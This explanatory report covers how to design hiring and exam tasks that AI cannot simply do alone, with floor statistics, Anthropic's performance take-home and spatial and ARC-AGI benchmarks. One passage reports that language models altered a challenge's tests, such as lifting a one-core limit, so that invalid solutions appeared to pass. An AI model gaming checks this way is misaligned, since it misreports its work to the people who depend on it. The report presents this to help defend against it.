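The calculation in step 3 is simplest when the AI never passes. If the floor is c, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − c)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of c that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For five runs the bound is 0.45. An AI that passes 45% of the time would still fail all five runs about 5% of the time, so five failures cannot rule out a floor that high. Ten failures in a row lower the bound to 0.26, and it takes 29 to bring it below 0.10. One pass in ten runs raises the bound from 0.26 to 0.39.

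| Ceiling on the floor | Clean runs needed | Information kept at the item's difficulty | Items needed to match 20 without floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90% | 23 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 82% | 25 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 67% | 30 |
| 0.30 | 9 | 54% | 38 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 33% | 60 |

Rejecting an item takes far fewer runs than admitting one. If the AI passes five runs out of five, the designer can conclude with the same confidence that its floor is at least 0.55, and can start revising the item right away.

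When designers try several low-effort strategies, Peh and colleagues divide the permitted 5% error among them. With four strategies and a success-rate ceiling of 0.10, each strategy would have to fail in 42 straight runs rather than 29. This is stricter than necessary, because a bad item is accepted only if its strongest strategy fails in every run, and 29 runs of that strategy already keep the risk below 5%.

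Repeated revision is a bigger danger. An item with a true floor of 0.3 has a 17% chance of passing a five-run test by luck. If a designer keeps making cosmetic changes that don't affect the floor and retests the item each time, it has a 60% chance of passing at least one of five tests. A designer who has revised an item several times should therefore test the final version with a larger set of new runs.

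The repeated runs also show how much luck the AI adds to a candidate's score. A pinned model can give different replies to the same prompt, and each candidate sees only one of them. Suppose true differences between candidates have a variance of 1, and a person's particular strengths and weaknesses add a variance of 3 on any single task. The test then needs 12 tasks to reach a reliability of 0.8. If the AI's varying replies add another 1 to the variance on each task, the test needs 16.

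### Finding the strongest cheap strategy

Peh and colleagues define a cheap strategy as one that takes no more than a set amount of effort and uses none of the skill being tested. The clearest example is pasting the whole task into the AI. A candidate can also paste it in pieces, relay each new message to the AI as it arrives, or make mechanical edits such as deleting every square bracket. Reading the materials closely and correcting the AI's mistakes is not a cheap strategy, because that is the skill the test is meant to measure.

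The floor is the success rate of the most effective low-effort strategy, because candidates are free to use it. At EPFL, telling GPT-4 to reason first raised its score by 9 points, and a student needs no knowledge of physics or chemistry to type that instruction. An examiner who had only pasted in the questions would have underestimated the score students could get with almost no effort.

Designers cannot list every strategy, and their intuitions about which questions the AI will do badly on are unreliable. *Designing life science assessments in the era of generative artificial intelligence* tested ChatGPT on take-home assignments from a doctoral course in molecular biology. The researchers expected it to match students on memory questions and fall behind on critical thinking. Students did outperform it, but the gap came from its poor results on "remember" and "apply" tasks, and simple changes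 to the prompt closed part of it.

The designer has to judge what counts as little effort. The ratings by Nikolic and colleagues offer a reasonable line between minor changes to a prompt, which count as little effort, and major ones, which don't. A floor measured with the pinned model holds only if candidates can't use a better one. For a take-home task or a remote test, the designer should run the strongest assistant that candidates could plausibly use.

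### What about 700 simulated runs found

Between 24 and 30 October 2026, Peh and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 questions for their own test and to a ten-task check of candidates' starting level. They saved about 700 cheap-strategy runs on one current commercial model. In 326 of these the simulated candidate pasted in everything at once, in 260 it pasted the task in pieces, and in 60 it relayed messages as they arrived. The rest were single or reworded pastes. Many features that item writers use to make a task harder made no difference:

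| Feature of the task | What the model did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts hidden in a side panel or behind a button | Earned full marks after the copier pasted them in | 5 of 5 on three tasks |
| A rule stated in the materials | Followed it | 10 of 10 |
| A multistep calculation | Got it right | 5 of 5 |
| Two figures that contradict each other | Spotted the contradiction | 10 of 10 |
| Mistakes in a draft that comes with its source | Fixed every one | 10 of 10 and 5 of 5 |
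| Materials in which people disagree or apply pressure | Chose the cautious option | All runs on two tasks |

Most of these features reward careful reading, which used to take effort and now takes the AI a few seconds. If a fact is hidden behind a button, a candidate who copies the material into the AI only has to click once more. Conflicting figures are a classic test of whether an analyst checks the data, but a candidate who pastes both figures into the AI gets a warning about the conflict without having looked for it.

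Hints meant for candidates also helped the AI, because they gave away part of what candidates were supposed to work out. In one task the right response was to hand a decision back to the person responsible for it, and the model mostly did so. When Peh and colleagues removed two sentences that pointed towards the issue, the model instead recommended a course of action in seven or eight runs out of ten. Item writers often add such sentences to be fair to candidates, so a designer who removes them has to confirm that careful people can still see the issue.

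Another idea was to test how well people instruct an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, by seeing whether bad instructions led it to make mistakes. The agent worked through a night of scripted messages that included demands for refunds and fake orders to cancel purchases. It issued no refunds and made no wrong cancellations, even when its instructions were a single line. Careless instructions would therefore have earned a candidate the same result as careful ones.

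The evidence that these features fail is fairly strong for the model tested, even with so few runs. If a model handles a feature in ten runs out of ten, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 74%. The evidence that any particular item has a low floor is much weaker. Most conditions had only five or ten runs, and the designers kept revising items against the same model until the items passed, so Peh and colleagues call the final rates optimistic. An AI assistant working for the design team marked every reply, and no human copier took part.

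The authors also work for the institute that is developing the SIAA Standard as a commercial test. They have not released the transcripts because these contain live questions, so outsiders can check the algebra but not the simulations. Some results are unfavorable to the authors' own questions, which makes selective reporting a little less likely.

### Structural items and items that rest on the model's habits

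Designers need to know why an item's floor is low, because the reason determines how far they can trust it. Peh and colleagues call an item structural if the way the task unfolds defeats the low-effort strategy. This happens when a passing answer depends on information that arrives after the candidate has given the AI its input, or on an action the strategy does not include, such as stopping an automated process.

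In the shop's test, for example, a message from the payment provider could arrive 20 minutes in and rule out the most obvious repair. No model, however capable, can account for that message in a reply written before it arrives. The floor is therefore zero by construction for a candidate who pastes once and submits, and the designer needs no runs to establish it. But another candidate could take a few seconds to paste in the new message too, so the designer still has to test what the assistant does with it.

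A habit-based item has a low floor because the model, working alone, tends to make a mistake that a careful person would fix before sending, such as leaving a template field unfilled. If it makes the mistake in a share η of its runs, the floor is 1 − η. Across the tasks and versions that Peh and colleagues tried, this share ranged from none to all of the runs.

Habits can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the skill. In one task, the designers added six facts to fill gaps in the materials, which did not change what a person had to do. When they pasted in the whole task, the model's mistake fell from nine runs in ten to four in ten. Taken at face value, this raised the floor from 0.1 to 0.6 and reduced the information the item kept from 82% to 25%, though with so few runs, chance could explain part of the change. When they pasted the task in pieces, the model still made the mistake every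 time, so a designer who tested only that strategy would have thought the item safe.

A physics test gives a more extreme example of how much wording can matter. For *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), researchers repeatedly showed chatbots screenshots of 21 questions on relativity in classical mechanics, translated into English. GPT-5.2 answered one of them incorrectly in 97% of attempts, although 87% of first-year physics students had answered it correctly. The researchers traced the failure to an artefact of the translation, so a small correction to the wording could remove it, even though the question looks ideal with a floor of about 0.03 and a high pass rate among people.

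This undermines a common way of making new versions of a test, which is to change a question's names, numbers and setting and treat the versions as interchangeable. They may be interchangeable for people but not for the AI. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend running the Copy & Paste Test on every version, and they expect to repeat it whenever the pinned model changes.

Both problems, untested strategies and unstable habits, appeared when Peh and colleagues re-examined their 16 test items. Ten had met the admission rule against a plain copier on the work alone. Five others depended on questions that candidates answer with the AI off, and one had to run entirely without AI. The researchers then compared the ten with the strongest low-effort strategies they could construct from the same runs. Only three held up in every condition. Two were structural items that had been exempt from runs.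 The third, which asked candidates to check a draft for errors, was one of eight that had qualified through simulation. Three more held up only against a candidate who pastes once and does not relay later messages, and the remaining four had to rely on the questions with the AI off.

A later test in November 2026 looks more reassuring. Peh and colleagues graded 155 plain-copier runs on 12 items under stricter marking rules, and only one run reached the passing standard. But the test again used plain copiers, and it had only about 13 runs per item. Even if none of an item's 13 runs pass, that shows only that its floor is below about 0.21. The routine screen for new items uses five runs, which is enough to identify tasks the AI can usually do alone but too few to certify a low floor. The researchers say this certification still has to be done.

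### A simpler check for teachers

Few teachers will run a model 29 times on every assignment. In *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)*, Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe (2026) propose adversarial stress testing, a check that needs no statistics. The teacher tries to meet the marking criteria with the AI tools students have, without showing the skill the assignment is meant to assess. If unedited AI output meets the standard, the assignment has failed, and the teacher redesigns it rather than threatening heavier penalties. Woodworth and colleagues describe the method as conceptual and say that nobody has systematically established how well it finds weaknesses.

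If the AI passes the task even once, that is a good reason to look at the task again. A single failure gives almost no reassurance, because it shows only that the floor is below 0.95. Five attempts are much better, because an AI that can pass an assignment half the time will pass at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. A teacher with time for only five should use the strongest model that students can get and the best prompt a lazy student might try.

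## Anthropic's engineering test and the models that beat it

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has repeatedly checked one of its hiring tests against its newest models and had to rebuild it. Tristan Hume, a lead on the team that makes Anthropic's programs run faster, designed every version of the test and gave an account of this in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* in January 2026. This is the best-documented case of its kind, because Hume explains his failed attempts as well as his successful ones. Anthropic has released an old version of the test, so outsiders have been able to run newer models on it.

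### A take-home test that allowed AI

In November 2023, Anthropic was buying far more AI chips than before and did not have enough performance engineers, who rewrite programs to run faster on the same chips. Hume asked on Twitter for candidates to get in touch, and more promising ones replied than the staff could interview. He spent two weeks designing a take-home test to sort them.

Anthropic normally asks candidates to do take-home tests without AI. Hume allowed AI on this test because engineers would have it on the job. He expected a long problem to be hard for an AI to complete, so candidates would still have to show their own skill. The test lasted four hours, which gave candidates time to understand an unfamiliar system and build debugging tools. They worked in their own editor with nobody watching.

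His other goals would suit most work samples. He wanted the problem to resemble the job without requiring narrow knowledge that a good engineer could learn after joining. He avoided problems that depend on a single insight, because luck would affect the score too much. He made the task too deep for strong candidates to finish, so that the best scores would not bunch at the top. He also wanted it to be fun, and many candidates worked past the time limit because they were enjoying themselves.

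### The simulated chip

Hume wrote a program that simulates an accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic AI needs. The chip does not exist, so no candidate has used it, but it resembles Google's TPUs. Candidates receive a slow program for the chip and must make the program produce the same results in fewer clock cycles, or ticks of the chip. Their score is the final cycle count.

The chip can run many operations in one cycle, but only if the programmer arranges for them to run together. According to *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026), the released version can run up to 12 ordinary arithmetic operations, six operations that each work on eight numbers at once, two loads from memory, two stores and one operation that controls the program's flow in each cycle. The starting program runs one operation at a time, so it leaves most of this capacity unused.

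The program sends 256 "walkers" down a branching tree of numbers for 16 rounds, according to *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* (2026). In each round, a walker reads the number at its current position and combines it with its own number in a scrambling calculation. The result decides which branch the walker takes next.

Packing the slots well makes the program much faster, but loading then limits its speed. The walkers need 256 × 16 = 4,096 numbers from the tree, and the chip can load only two per cycle, so fetching each one separately takes at least 2,048 cycles. The programmer corsix explains how to get past this limit in *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*. The top of the tree has only one position, so the program can load that number once and share it among all the walkers. One level down there are two positions, so it can load both numbers and pick the right one for each walker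 with a quick operation. Further down, picking takes more operations and eventually becomes slower than loading.

The program handles walkers in groups of eight, so it makes 32 × 16 = 512 group loads. By corsix's count, it can usefully replace more than 280 of them. That leaves fewer than 232 group loads, or 1,856 single loads, which take less than 928 cycles. A total below 1,000 cycles is therefore possible, but only if the programmer keeps nearly every slot of the chip busy.

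corsix calls the test an "OK proxy" for compiler engineering, the job of writing software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The test leaves out several standard difficulties. For example, every instruction takes exactly one cycle, while some take much longer on real chips.

### Early results

About 1,000 candidates took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. Hume found it especially valuable for assessing people with little experience on paper. Several of the team's best engineers joined straight from their undergraduate degrees, and Anthropic was confident enough to hire them because of their scores.

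Hume writes that the test "proved predictive". His evidence is one early candidate who scored far above everyone else, joined in February 2024 and soon worked around a fault that was blocking a launch. That is encouraging, but it is one case. Anthropic has not published a figure for the test's predictive validity, and it cannot know how many good engineers the test turned away.

### How Claude Opus 4 beat the first version

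By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run programs by itself. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which produced a faster program than almost any human had within the four-hour limit.

When a test gives a continuous score instead of a pass or fail, the AI's score becomes a floor. Candidates can submit either their own program or the AI's, so a sensible candidate gets the better of the two scores. Anyone who would have scored below the AI can match it, so the test distinguishes only among people who can beat it. At most the upper half of candidates could beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only the very strongest could beat Opus 4.

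Something similar had already happened to a live interview question that Hume wrote in 2023. He designed it to depend more on problem-solving than on knowledge, because early Claude models answered the standard questions well. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic was still using the question in January 2026 because its other live questions were no more resistant to AI.

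Hume thought the take-home test would be straightforward to fix. The problem was far deeper than anyone could explore in four hours, so he used Opus 4 to find where the model began to struggle and started version 2 there. Candidates now received a program that took 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the slow program in the released version, according to the notes Anthropic (2026) published with the code. Hume also tidied the starting code, added features to the chip and removed the need to divide work among several processor cores, which Claude could already do. Version 2 put more weight on clever ideas and less on debugging and writing a lot of code.

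Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, because candidates struggled to find four free hours, which delayed hiring by weeks. The shorter limit probably made the test easier for AI to beat. He had originally relied on a long problem to protect the test from AI, and people spend much of a short test just understanding the task.

### How Claude Opus 4.5 beat the second

Version 2 worked for several months. When Hume gave it to an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the model reached the pass mark in under an hour. It then stopped because it concluded that memory speed ruled out further progress. Most people reach the same conclusion. The obstacle is probably the load limit that corsix describes.

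After Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it worked for a while longer, found the trick and kept improving the program. At the two-hour mark, it had matched the best score any human had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. A candidate would not have known the achievable count, so this run overstates what someone would have scored by only copying the model's answers. But the test was still unsafe because the model had passed before Hume gave it the hint.

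Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, went further and said that within two hours, the model had scored higher than any human candidate ever. A footnote adds that this result came from running several attempts at once and selecting among them, and that without a time limit, the model in Claude Code matched the best human candidate ever. That seems to conflict with Hume's account, in which the best human working without a time limit is still well ahead of Claude. The two are compatible if the best human candidate in the footnote had a two-hour limit.

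### The fixes that Hume rejected

Some colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume expected a ban to be hard to enforce. He also thought that because people at Anthropic still did valuable work while using AI, a test should be able to let them stand out under the same conditions.

Others suggested keeping the test and asking candidates to do much better than Claude Code does alone. In principle this is a sound way to deal with a floor, because it gives no credit for anything the AI supplies. Hume objected that Opus 4.5 was too fast. People typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then the model had already passed. Candidates who tried to steer it would always be catching up with changes it had already made, and their best strategy might be to sit back and watch, in which case the company would learn nothing about them.

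Hume also considered how performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time. They debug difficult problems, design systems, work out how to check that those systems are correct, and simplify Claude's code. A test of these skills would match the job better than any of his versions, but he found the skills hard to mark objectively without a lot of time or a shared knowledge of the company's systems.

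### The replacement that fell to longer thinking

Hume's next idea was a harder problem of the same kind, taken from one of the trickier improvements he had made at work. The task was to transpose a table of data, turning its rows into columns, inside the chip's fast memory. This memory is divided into banks that can each serve only one request at a time, so requests to the same bank have to wait for each other. A simple transposition causes many of these conflicts. Claude helped him build the new test in less than a day.

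When Hume tried the problem on Opus 4.5, the model found a solution he had not thought of, which was to leave the data as it was and rearrange the whole calculation to fit. This would not have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. The model then made some progress but could not find the most efficient solution, and Hume seemed to have his new test.

He still had doubts, so he ran the same model on the same task again with "ultrathink", a Claude Code feature that lets the model reason for longer before answering. This time it solved the problem and used the tricks for avoiding bank conflicts.

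Any candidate could have chosen the same setting without knowing anything about chips. In Peh and colleagues' terms, the earlier trials had underestimated the floor because they left out longer thinking, a strategy that takes little effort. If Hume had stopped one run sooner, he would have sent candidates a test that rewarded knowing about the setting. Other tests have the same weakness because many products let users raise a model's reasoning effort.

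Hume attributes the failure to choosing a problem that was too familiar. He had worked out his solution from first principles, but engineers have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts on many kinds of chip, so Claude had plenty of examples in its training data.

### Puzzles with a tiny instruction set

For the third version, Hume looked for a problem so unusual that human reasoning could beat the model's wider experience. He took the idea from Zachtronics' programming games. In one of them, *Shenzhen I/O*, the player programs several small chips that communicate with each other. Each chip holds only about ten instructions and one or two values, so players learn to use the program's current position as a kind of memory. Being at line 4 rather than line 7, for example, records what has already happened.

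The new test consists of several puzzles of this type. Candidates write programs in a very small, restrictive instruction set, using as few instructions as they can. Hume built one puzzle of medium difficulty and gave it to Opus 4.5, which failed. He then wrote more puzzles and asked colleagues who knew the problem less well than he did to confirm that people could still outperform Claude.

The test comes with no debugging tools, and the code that candidates receive only checks whether a solution is valid. Candidates can add a few print statements to see what their program is doing, or ask an AI to build a proper debugger in a few minutes. Hume wants to measure, among other things, how well they decide how much effort to put into tools. AI is still useful in the test, but as of January 2026 it could not complete the test alone.

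Hume was "reasonably happy" with the result. He thought separate puzzles might make scores less variable than one large problem would, as adding similar tasks usually does. Early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, and one of his most capable colleagues outscored every candidate so far. He gives no figures for the correlation or the number of candidates. Past work is a weaker check than performance after hiring, especially for this test, because its predecessor was most useful for people with little past work to show.

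The replacement puzzles are less realistic than the original test. Performance engineers at Anthropic don't write ten-instruction programs for imaginary chips, and the puzzles leave out most of the debugging and design that now fill their working day. The new test therefore risks what Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Hume accepts this with regret, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." He argues that the original worked because it resembled real work, and that the replacement works because it "simulates novel work". His claim about the replacement is plausible, but it needs evidence from the people Anthropic hires with it.

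The evidence that the puzzles resist AI is also weaker than it looks. Hume does not report how many times he ran Opus 4.5 on them or whether he used longer thinking, which had just defeated the previous design. Nothing in the puzzles' structure prevents a stronger model from solving them, so the low score AI gets without human help depends on the limits of one model from 2025.

### Cycle counts from 2,164 to 999

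In January 2026 Anthropic released the original test as an open challenge without a time limit. It combines the slow initial program from version 1 with the chip from version 2, so final scores can be compared with those from version 2. Claude's best result when Opus 4.5 launched was 1,487 cycles, and the company invited anyone who got below that to send in their code with a résumé.

People soon tried newer models on the test. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* describes how Yi gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and later passed that model's solution to Claude Opus 4.6. The investment firm Paradigm now hosts a community leaderboard, described in its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which listed further runs as of July 2026. In one of them, Claude Fable 5 produced a solution that ran in 999 cycles.

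| Cycles | Model | Conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness | Anthropic |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual Claude Code session, about equal to the best human in two hours | Anthropic |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness | Anthropic |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours of computation | Anthropic |
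| 1,523 | GPT-5.4 | About two hours in one session | Yi |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | Anthropic |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 | One three-hour attempt at maximum effort | Paradigm |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | Anthropic |
| 1,347 | GPT-5.4 | The same session, continued | Yi |
| 1,280 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Starting from GPT-5.4's solution | Yi |
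| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | One four-hour attempt at maximum effort | Paradigm |

These figures do not form a fair ranking of models. Opus 4.5's results range from 1,790 to 1,363 cycles, a difference of 24%, depending on how long it ran and what software surrounded it. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 reached 1,990 cycles in a single three-hour attempt and 1,404 after 48 hours of repeated improvement. Most rows show a single run, and Paradigm warns that its figures are "not guaranteed reproducible".

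The newest models may also have benefited from published work on the problem. By mid-February 2026, sambhavg had published a solution of 1,218 cycles and corsix had explained the main ideas needed to get below 1,000. A model trained later could have seen both, and one with web access could have looked them up. The result of 999 cycles therefore shows what a candidate could now get from an AI on this task, but not how well Fable 5 would do on a new problem of the same depth.

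On the first day after the release, every solution Anthropic received that scored below 1,300 cycles was invalid, because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. In one example, a model writes a program for several processor cores, finds that it runs no faster, and "corrects" the setting that deliberately limits the chip to one core. An employer who marks code automatically should therefore run it against a protected copy of the tests, since even an honest candidate may not notice what the AI has changed.

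Anthropic says the best human score is "substantially better" than 1,363 but will not disclose the number, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Fable 5 has beaten it.

How little work a good score requires matters more to an employer than the record. Yi adapted a file of instructions from another project with Claude's help, then typed about five short sentences during the whole experiment. When GPT-5.4 stopped early, Yi wrote "keep going". That was enough to beat the best two-hour human result and, later, Anthropic's threshold of 1,487. An employer can see similar scores from people who worked much harder. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo began with no idea what the terms in the task meant, used a chatbot partly as a teacher and reached 1,474. Anthropic did warn that new models might change what impressed it.

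### What Anthropic does now

In October 2026, another Anthropic manager, Felix Rieseberg, stopped giving candidates more ordinary coding interviews, as he writes in *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026). He has led engineering on the Claude.ai website and the Claude Code desktop app. He used to find small programming exercises "a weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams, but Claude is now better at them, and he says his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests.

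This last observation is weak evidence if his engineers all had to pass coding interviews to be hired, because their scores then cover only a narrow range. His argument about the job is stronger. When AI writes most of the code, an engineer's value depends more on choosing what to build, and a short exercise with a fixed goal doesn't test that.

Seldo's *A proposal* (2026) points out that many people took Rieseberg's post for company policy. The change applies only to his team, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). Anthropic's general guidance still asks applicants not to use Claude in live interviews or take-home tests unless told otherwise. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a Chinese report from June, describes five rounds of interviews, all without AI. One round covers the candidate's values and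 views on AI risk, and a low score there can rule out a candidate who passed every technical round.

Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement. For now he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. A prototype is closer to his team's work than an exercise, but he can't tell how much of it came from an AI. Relying on portfolios may also disadvantage newcomers, whom Rieseberg wants to encourage and for whom Hume's test worked best. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before, and that its hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise.

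Most other technology employers still test applicants' skills. TechSpot cites an October survey of 1,500 employers by the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, which found that 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test when people first apply. Around 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions to stop candidates from using AI.

Anthropic has not announced that it has withdrawn Hume's puzzles, and on 30 October TechSpot described them as the current version of the test. But TechSpot relied on Hume's account from January. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then and has not published their scores on the puzzles. The second version of the test lasted about six months, and by December 2026 the third was at least ten months old.

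## Choosing tasks that current models do badly, such as spatial puzzles

Hume kept the puzzles in his third test because his colleagues solved them and Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Other designers can also test candidates on tasks that people can do and current models cannot. Sources of such tasks include spatial and visual problems, and puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out. Models were far behind people on both in 2025, but by late 2026 the best models had solved the main benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles and caught up with people on some spatial tasks.

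### Finding tasks that people pass and models fail

Websites have long used the same idea in CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and picture grids that separate human visitors from programs. A CAPTCHA works best when every person passes it, but a skill test must also separate candidates from each other, and the differences in their results must come from the skill the employer wants to measure.

Tasks that are easy for people but hard for models are already scarce. *StateSight* (2026) compared people with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on puzzles about reconstructing a spatial arrangement. Of the 60 puzzles in the human comparison, 19 were easy for people, and only five of those were too hard for both models. Both models also missed 16 of the 22 puzzles that people found hard, but a test made of those would mostly give everyone low scores.

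Blind guessing alone gives a four-option question an AI floor of at least 0.25, so a designer who caps that floor at 0.10 must reject it. Asking for a number or a drawing instead removes most of the benefit of guessing.

### Why pictures and viewpoints have been hard

Psychologists use several standard kinds of spatial question. In a mental rotation question, the candidate decides which drawings show the same object turned round. In a folding question, the candidate works out what a flat pattern will look like when folded. In a perspective-taking question, the candidate describes a scene as someone standing elsewhere would see it. Reading technical diagrams often requires more than one of these abilities, for instance when an engineer pictures a part from drawings of its front, top and side.

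Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *S-Mind*, looked for the cause of these failures inside small open models. They trained a decoder to read spatial positions from a model's internal state after it had processed several photographs of one scene. The decoder recovered 61% of the points in the first photograph but only 11% of the points in the others, which it had to place in the same space. The model had processed each photograph separately and barely combined them. The models also handled changes of viewpoint badly. The decoded scene gave the right relation between two objects 95% of the time when the researchers rotated it themselves, but only 33% to 47% of the time when they relied on the model to have rotated it. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT or Claude in this way, so this explanation may not apply to them.

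Some of the difficulty of spatial puzzles comes from the picture itself. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on spatial puzzles written out as text. The model solved 78% of the easy mental rotation puzzles and 89% of the easy folding puzzles, but only 36% of the hard folding puzzles, so turning a picture into words does not remove all of the difficulty.

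### Spatial scores from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, Cai, Wang and colleagues began comparing it with rival models and with people on eight spatial benchmarks containing about 24,000 questions (*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, 2025). GPT-5 was the best model overall and reached human level at some simpler tasks, such as estimating the size of a room. But it scored 42% on MMSI, a set of questions that mostly involve several images, while people scored 97%. On MindCube-Tiny, which tests whether a model can combine views of a scene, GPT-5 scored 56% and people scored 95%. On three-dimensional mental rotation, it did worse than guessing.

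The wide gaps between people and models on spatial questions do not guarantee the low floor that a designer needs. If GPT-5 had a 56% chance of answering each MindCube question correctly, each question would keep only 28% of its information for a person whose ability equals its difficulty. An MMSI question would keep 41%. A test built from these questions would need two to four times as many of them to make up for the loss, even though models score well below people on them.

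*The Effectiveness of AI Language Models as Tutors for Spatial Visualization Training* (Lynch and Raju, 2026) evaluated AI models on four tests that engineering educators commonly give to students. The tests cover matching a rotation, folding a pattern, finding the two rotated copies of an object among four drawings, and picturing the cross-section of a cut solid. With one simple prompt, ChatGPT 5.2 got 1 of 30 rotation questions right and Claude got 7. Random guessing among the five options would average 6. The best result on any of the four tests was Gemini's 8 out of 24. Engineering students who have had spatial instruction often average more than 60% to 70% on three of these tests.

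Lynch and Raju then tried four prompts in sequence, and the last two told the AI which of its answers were correct. ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 13.75 out of 30 (46%) on the rotation test, although the paper's conclusion puts every tool at roughly a third or less. A candidate would not get that feedback, so 46% is too high. The other scores may be too low, because the researchers uploaded old paper tests as whole files or batches of screenshots, and ChatGPT rejected the file for the rotation test. A candidate could crop each question and choose a stronger model.

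Newer models have closed much of the gap, but unevenly. In November 2026, Fu and colleagues measured 84% on MindCube-Tiny for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at low reasoning effort. Tencent's Hy4 reached 91%, close to the human score of 95%. On ViewSpatial, a benchmark of perspective-taking, GPT-6 Astra scored only 57% and Opus 5.5 only 56%.

Scores on folding puzzles changed more abruptly. In one task from the *MindTopo* benchmark (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models saw a flat sheet marked with dots and had to pick out the same dots from the lettered ones in a picture of the folded sheet. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10% of the 300 puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, solved 69%. If those averages applied to every puzzle, each one would have kept 82% of its information when candidates used the older model and 18% when they used the newer one. A designer who had carefully checked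 how well models did on these puzzles in July would have had a nearly useless test in September.

GPT-6 Astra still trails people elsewhere in the benchmark, averaging 76% on reasoning questions in the easier half, compared with 94% for people. It matched people at flat mazes and at turning pipes to connect them, but was far behind at counting holes in a solid board and untangling ropes.

A designer cannot predict from the label "spatial" whether models will do badly on a task. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on the 80 questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* and 10% on the folding puzzles. The newest model is not always the strongest either. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on 500 spatial questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 74%. The designer therefore has to run each item on several models, and may have to repeat this even when no new flagship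 has appeared, because specialised training can improve existing models. Fu and colleagues used it to raise a small open model's score on MindCube-Tiny from 46% to 88%.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

The best-known puzzles of this kind come from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks created by the AI researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out what their moves do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, tests the games on people to make sure people can solve them.

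Models had trouble with such puzzles partly because they do best on problems that resemble their training data, as Hume found with his transposition task. A game without instructions also requires the player to remember what it has already tried. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled once the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Some of the apparent weakness therefore came from the software around the model.

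In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on version 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on 24 July, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records, and it had already reached 90.4% on version 2. For the next few weeks, an employer could reasonably have thought that games with unknown rules were beyond AI. The later scores come from the results table that ARC Prize keeps:

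| Date in 2026 | Model | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

AI systems went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-3 to solving it in about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. NVIDIA (2026) had already reported a score of 100% in August for an agent system built around Opus 5.

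Scoring candidates on how efficiently they play instead of whether they win would not have made these games valid tests, because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

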